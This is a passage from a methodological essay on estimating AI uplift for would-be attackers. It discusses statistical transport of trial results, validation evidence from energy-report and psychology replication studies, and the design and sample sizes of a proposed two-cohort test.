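Best estimates have a different weakness, because the term can mean either the most likely value or the average. Suppose experts think there's a 90% chance that the uplift is 2 points and a 10% chance that it is 50. The most likely value is 2 points, but the average is 6.8. If harm rises in proportion to uplift, the average is the figure to compare with the cost of safeguards. If several successful attacks at once would overwhelm hospitals or the police, using the average uplift would underestimate the danger, so the analyst should calculate the expected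 harm for each possible uplift and then average those harms.

A reasonable compromise is to use worst-case limits only for quantities that the evidence limits, such as the share of misusers outside the trial's range. For everything else, the analyst can state a distribution and show how doubling the most doubtful figure affects the decision.

### When a few people account for most of the harm

The average uplift across all misusers can be almost impossible to measure even when AI makes a successful attack much more likely. Suppose 1,000 people would attempt an attack. Of these, 990 have no chance of success with or without AI, while AI raises the other ten people's chances from 1% to 4% each. The average uplift is only 0.03 percentage points, but the chance that at least one person succeeds rises from about 10% to 34% if their attempts are independent.

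A trial of 1,000 people with the same mix, half of them with AI access, would include only about five capable people in each arm. In most such trials nobody in either arm would succeed, so researchers would see no sign of the fourfold increase. Recruiting only capable people would help, but a trial would still need about 840 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 4%. When success is rare, researchers will probably have to measure progress through earlier stages and accept the problems of surrogate outcomes.

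The average gain is especially misleading if some misusers would do much more damage than others. In the main example, 40 of the 100 misusers are low-skill and gain 5 percentage points, while the other 60 are high-skill and gain 20. AI access therefore adds two low-skill successes and twelve high-skill ones. If each low-skill success harmed ten people and each high-skill success harmed 1,000, the added low-skill successes would harm 20 people and the added high-skill ones 12,000. Nearly all the additional harm depends on the high-skill group's gain, so a rough estimate for that group would be more useful than a precise estimate of the overall 14-point gain.

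This is another argument for testing unusually capable people, besides the upper bound they might provide for safeguards. But the most capable people aren't necessarily those who gain most. In RAND's cyber trial, novices appeared to gain more than technical participants on the easiest exercise. A state laboratory might already be likely to succeed and gain little from AI, while a small group that has good equipment but lacks one skill might gain a great deal. If researchers can recruit only one unusual group, people who narrowly fail without AI may be a better choice than the best experts.

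## How well has transport predicted results that were later observed?

A transported estimate is a prediction, and researchers can check it by running the same experiment in the second population. They predict the effect there from the outcomes of the first population and only the traits of the second, then measure the actual effect. Nobody can do this with misusers, but economists and psychologists have done it with other people. The results of the housing experiment described earlier were mildly encouraging but imprecise, and those of two much larger tests were worse.

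### Energy reports to American households

The company Opower sends households letters that compare their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save energy. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) studied 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households. He used detailed data on 508,295 households in the first ten trials to predict the average saving in the next 101.

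The conditions looked good for transport. Allcott notes that the letters were much the same everywhere and that only about 0.6% of households opted out in the first year of an average programme. The outcome was electricity use in every programme. He had 12 traits available and adjusted for the ones that changed the size of the saving. Homes with electric heating, for example, saved about one percentage point more than other homes.

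| Average for the 101 later trials | Reduction in electricity use |
|---|---|
| Predicted by regression | 1.92% |
| Predicted by reweighting | 1.67% |
| Measured | 1.26% |

The average saving in the first ten trials was about 1.7%, so reweighting barely changed the estimate and regression moved it further from the savings later measured. Regression raised the prediction mainly because 36% of homes in the later trials had electric heating, compared with 12% in the first ten. Electric heating did affect savings, but the later trials differed in other ways that reduced savings by more. Predictions for individual sites were uncorrelated with the measured savings. The samples were too large for chance to explain the errors.

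Allcott traces much of the failure to how the sites were chosen. Electricity companies with richer and more environmentally minded customers tended to sign up first, and those customers responded more to the letters. Many companies started with heavy users, who could save more electricity, and added other customers later. Investor-owned companies mostly joined later and saved less.

Several of these differences are between electricity companies rather than households. Nearly all the later sites were close to the first ten on the continuous household traits he adjusted for, but 61 of the 101 fell outside the range of the first ten on characteristics of the companies and their areas. Checking overlap only among households would have found few problems. Even the company-level characteristics explained just under a third of the decline in savings over time.

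In uplift research, the equivalent of a site is the organisation that runs a trial and the places where it recruits. People who answer an advertisement for an AI study may be keener on AI than others with the same education, and may gain more from it. A company that mainly tests its own contractors could have a different bias. Combining several trials would not remove a bias they all shared, just as combining ten energy trials didn't.

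Allcott found that extrapolating from randomised trials at other sites estimated the effect at a site more accurately than using that site's own records without a randomised control group. Records of real misusers are therefore not necessarily a better guide to uplift than a trial of other people.

### Replications of psychology experiments

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used data from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments, covering 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites that had tested the same hypothesis, they used the full results from one site and only the participants' traits from the other to calculate an interval that should contain the second site's result 95% of the time. The traits were mostly demographic, such as age, gender, education, income and political views.

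The intervals contained the second site's result less often than that, whether or not the researchers adjusted for the traits. The adjusted intervals sometimes did worse because they understated the remaining uncertainty. Adjustment also didn't reliably bring the estimate closer to the second site's result.

To see what adjustment can and can't correct, let u(z) be the testers' uplift at each level of a trait and u*(z) the misusers'. Jin and colleagues' way of splitting the difference between two sites then becomes:

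uplift in misusers − uplift in testers = Σz u(z)[P*(z) − P(z)] + Σz P*(z)[u*(z) − u(z)]

Reweighting corrects the first sum, which comes from the different mix of traits, but not the second, which comes from testers and misusers with the same traits gaining different amounts. In the main example, the first sum is 6 points and the second is zero by assumption. If highly skilled misusers gained 30 points instead of 20, the second sum would also be 6 points. The uplift for misusers would then be 20 points, but reweighting would still give 14.

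In real data, the second sum can be much larger than the first. Jin and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues' study of welfare-to-work experiments, in which differences in participants' traits explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites. These results depend partly on which traits were available. Age and income may have little effect on how people respond to a psychology experiment, and a direct measure of the relevant trait might have explained more. But uplift trials also tend to record education and past experience, and the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear evidence that either kind of experience it measured changed the uplift.

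*Assessing Methods for Generalizing Experimental Impact Estimates to Target Populations* (Kern, Stuart and colleagues, 2016) reported a more favourable result. It compared several weighting methods with a flexible outcome model called Bayesian additive regression trees. According to Jin and colleagues, the adjusted estimates in its multi-site data were right on average across sites. Estimates can be right on average even if every one of them is bad. For example, a method that is 10 points too high at half the sites and 10 points too low at the rest has an average error of zero. That might satisfy somebody who runs a programme at all the sites, but a regulator worried about misuse has only one target population and needs the prediction for that population to be right.

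### Predicting the size of the error

Jin and colleagues also compared the unexplained difference between two sites with the difference in their measured traits, expressing both in standard deviations. The unexplained difference was usually no larger than the difference in traits. Intervals based on this pattern contained the second site's result about as often as intended for most hypotheses, and were much narrower than worst-case intervals.

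They attribute this to the many small, accidental differences that arise when laboratories try to run identical experiments, which affect measured and unmeasured traits to a similar degree. They caution that the pattern may not hold when the recruitment strategy changes, for instance if one study uses university students and another only middle-aged people. Testers and misusers differ at least that much. The rule would also be of little practical help in the main example, where the share of highly skilled people differs between the populations by one standard deviation. It would give an interval of 14 points plus or minus 69, however many testers took part.

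### What made prediction harder

*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) lists four ways a study can differ from its target: the people, the setting, the treatment and the outcome. Most transport methods adjust only for differences in the people and assume there are no others. The energy trials and the psychology replications nearly met that assumption for treatments and outcomes, but prediction still went wrong. An estimate for misusers would have to account for all four differences, since misusers may use a newer AI system, work without a researcher's schedule and attempt something other than the trial's task.

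A medical example shows how much the setting can matter. Allcott describes two trials of surgery on the carotid artery in the neck. The trials accepted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials found it effective, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that hadn't taken part. If the patients were the same and the surgeons were worse, no adjustment for patients' traits could have predicted this.

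Choosing sites at random worked better than statistical adjustment. When Allcott drew sites at random from the 111, the average of even a fairly small sample predicted the overall average better than the same number of early sites did. Adjusting for company characteristics also helped, but was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and there are far fewer comparable uplift trials than that. Researchers can't draw misusers at random, but they could draw their testers at random from a broad list of recruitment sources instead of using the closest partner.

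### Students and professionals

Software engineering would be a good place to test transport for skilled tasks, because its researchers have long argued about whether students can stand in for professionals. Frattini and colleagues write that this debate has relied mostly on assumptions and anecdotes, with few direct tests, and that to their knowledge nobody in the field had adopted transport methods. They use the simulation described earlier to show how such a test might work, but leave real experiments to future work.

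They do advise a researcher who already has a sample of students to recruit a few senior engineers instead of many more students. In the main example, about 96% of the variance in the transported estimate of 14 points comes from the highly skilled fifth of the testers, so adding low-skill testers would hardly make the estimate more precise. A few engineers may not be enough, though, because each would carry a very large weight.

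Frattini and colleagues also warn that years of employment are a poor measure of experience, because an engineer who has worked twice as long isn't necessarily twice as experienced. A comparison of students with professionals would therefore need to test skill as well as record job titles.

### A test with two cohorts

The uplift trials described earlier don't provide a check of this kind. RAND's cyber trial and OpenAI's 2024 trial come closest, because each included groups with different levels of skill. To turn such a design into a test of transport, researchers would have to predict one group's uplift from the other's before anybody looked at the second group's results. They could do it as follows:

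1. Recruit two cohorts with different mixes of skill, such as one made up mainly of students and one with many professionals. Both must contain some people at every level of skill.
2. Give everybody a practical test of skill, then randomly assign AI access within each cohort. Use the same version of the system, the same harmless task and the same scoring, at the same time.
3. Give an analyst the first cohort's full results and the second cohort's traits. The analyst publishes a prediction with an interval.
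4. Show the analyst how far people in each arm of the second cohort got, but not who succeeded. The analyst publishes another prediction that uses this progress as a mediator.
5. Release the second cohort's outcomes and compare them with the predictions.

The analyst should register several predictions from traits to find out which method comes closest. Suppose the two cohorts have the same skill mixes as the testers and misusers in the main example, and that degrees indicate skill as accurately as the proxy did earlier.

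| Hypothetical method | Predicted uplift in the second cohort |
|---|---|
| Apply the first cohort's result unchanged | 8 points |
| Reweight by whether people have a degree | 9.6 points |
| Reweight by measured skill | 14 points |

If the measured uplift were 14 points, the researchers would learn that adjusting for skill was enough and how much accuracy they lost by relying on degrees. The degree-based prediction most resembles the prediction an analyst could make for misusers.

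The mediator prediction helps locate an error. If the prediction from skill fails but the prediction from skill and progress succeeds, the cohorts probably differ in something that affects how far people get, such as patience or equipment. If both fail, people with the same skill who have reached the same stage may still differ in their chance of finishing. The analyst should also register a prediction that uses progress without skill. That method failed badly in the earlier example with hidden skill, and a two-cohort test would show whether it also fails on real data.

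### How many people would the test need?

Start with the simplest question, whether the uplift in the two cohorts differs at all. With n people in each arm of each cohort, the variances of the two measured uplifts are:

first cohort: (0.16 × 0.84 + 0.08 × 0.92) / n = 0.208 / n

second cohort: (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.14 × 0.86) / n = 0.322 / n

The standard error of the gap between them is √(0.53 / n). The gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors wide for an 80% chance of detecting it. The true gap is 6 points, so n = 2.8² × 0.53 / 0.06², or about 1,150 people per arm. With four arms, the researchers need about 4,600 people.

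Testing the transported prediction takes more participants because the prediction's variance is about 0.75 / n, more than twice that of the uplift measured in the second cohort. The variance is this high because the prediction depends heavily on the few highly skilled people in the first cohort.

| What the researchers want an 80% chance of doing | People in each arm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that uplift differs between the cohorts (8 against 14 points) | 1,150 | 4,600 |
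| Noticing that the transported prediction is 6 points too high | 2,300 | 9,300 |
| Showing that a correct prediction is within 3 points of the truth | 10,200 | 41,000 |

The last row is demanding because failing to find an error doesn't show that the error is small. Suppose each cohort had 150 people, about the size of the 2025 laboratory trial. The standard error of the difference between prediction and measurement would be 12 points, so any measured uplift from about −9 to 37 points would be compatible with a prediction of 14. If the second cohort's true uplift were only 8 points, the test would detect the error about 8% of the time, so passing it would be little evidence that transport had worked. Allcott mentions an evaluation of American job training with the same weakness. It averaged 270 people per site, too few to reject the hypothesis that the training had the same effect everywhere.

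Putting 9,300 people through eight weeks of laboratory work is impractical, but the test becomes feasible with short computer tasks, because each person can do several. If everybody attempted ten tasks of similar difficulty, five with AI and five without, about 930 people would provide as much information as 9,300 people attempting one task each. This assumes that equally skilled people gain about equally and that luck on one task is unrelated to luck on the next. If either assumption were wrong, the researchers would need more people. They would also have to randomize the order of the tasks and check whether people used what they had learned from the AI system on the tasks without it.

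Results from such a test would apply more to computer work than to laboratory work. The test would still be worth doing first, because if transport failed in this easier case, there would be little point in paying for a laboratory version.

### From lawful cohorts to misusers

Suppose the second cohort's uplift is 14 points, as predicted. Everyone in both cohorts agreed to take part, had permission to do the task and faced no punishment for it, so the test could not show whether real intent to cause harm or fear of arrest changes the uplift.

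The test would also be easier than the real task because the researchers can measure the second cohort's skill directly, whereas for misusers they would have to rely on court records, banned accounts or experts' guesses. They could reproduce part of this difficulty by giving the analyst only an outside survey of the second cohort's profession, or only the records of people who had come to somebody's attention.

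A failed prediction would be more informative than a successful one. If researchers couldn't predict professionals' uplift from students' uplift, even with a good measure of skill, the same AI system and the same task, it would be hard to defend a prediction for misusers made with fewer of these advantages.

Repeating the test with other pairs of cohorts and other tasks would show how large the errors usually are. Suppose the errors across twenty pairs had a standard deviation of 5 points after allowing for sampling error. An analyst would then widen the 95% interval of a transported estimate with a standard error of 2 points from about ±4 points to about ±11. Even the wider interval would probably be too narrow for misusers, who differ from all the cohorts in ways that the cohorts don't differ from one another.
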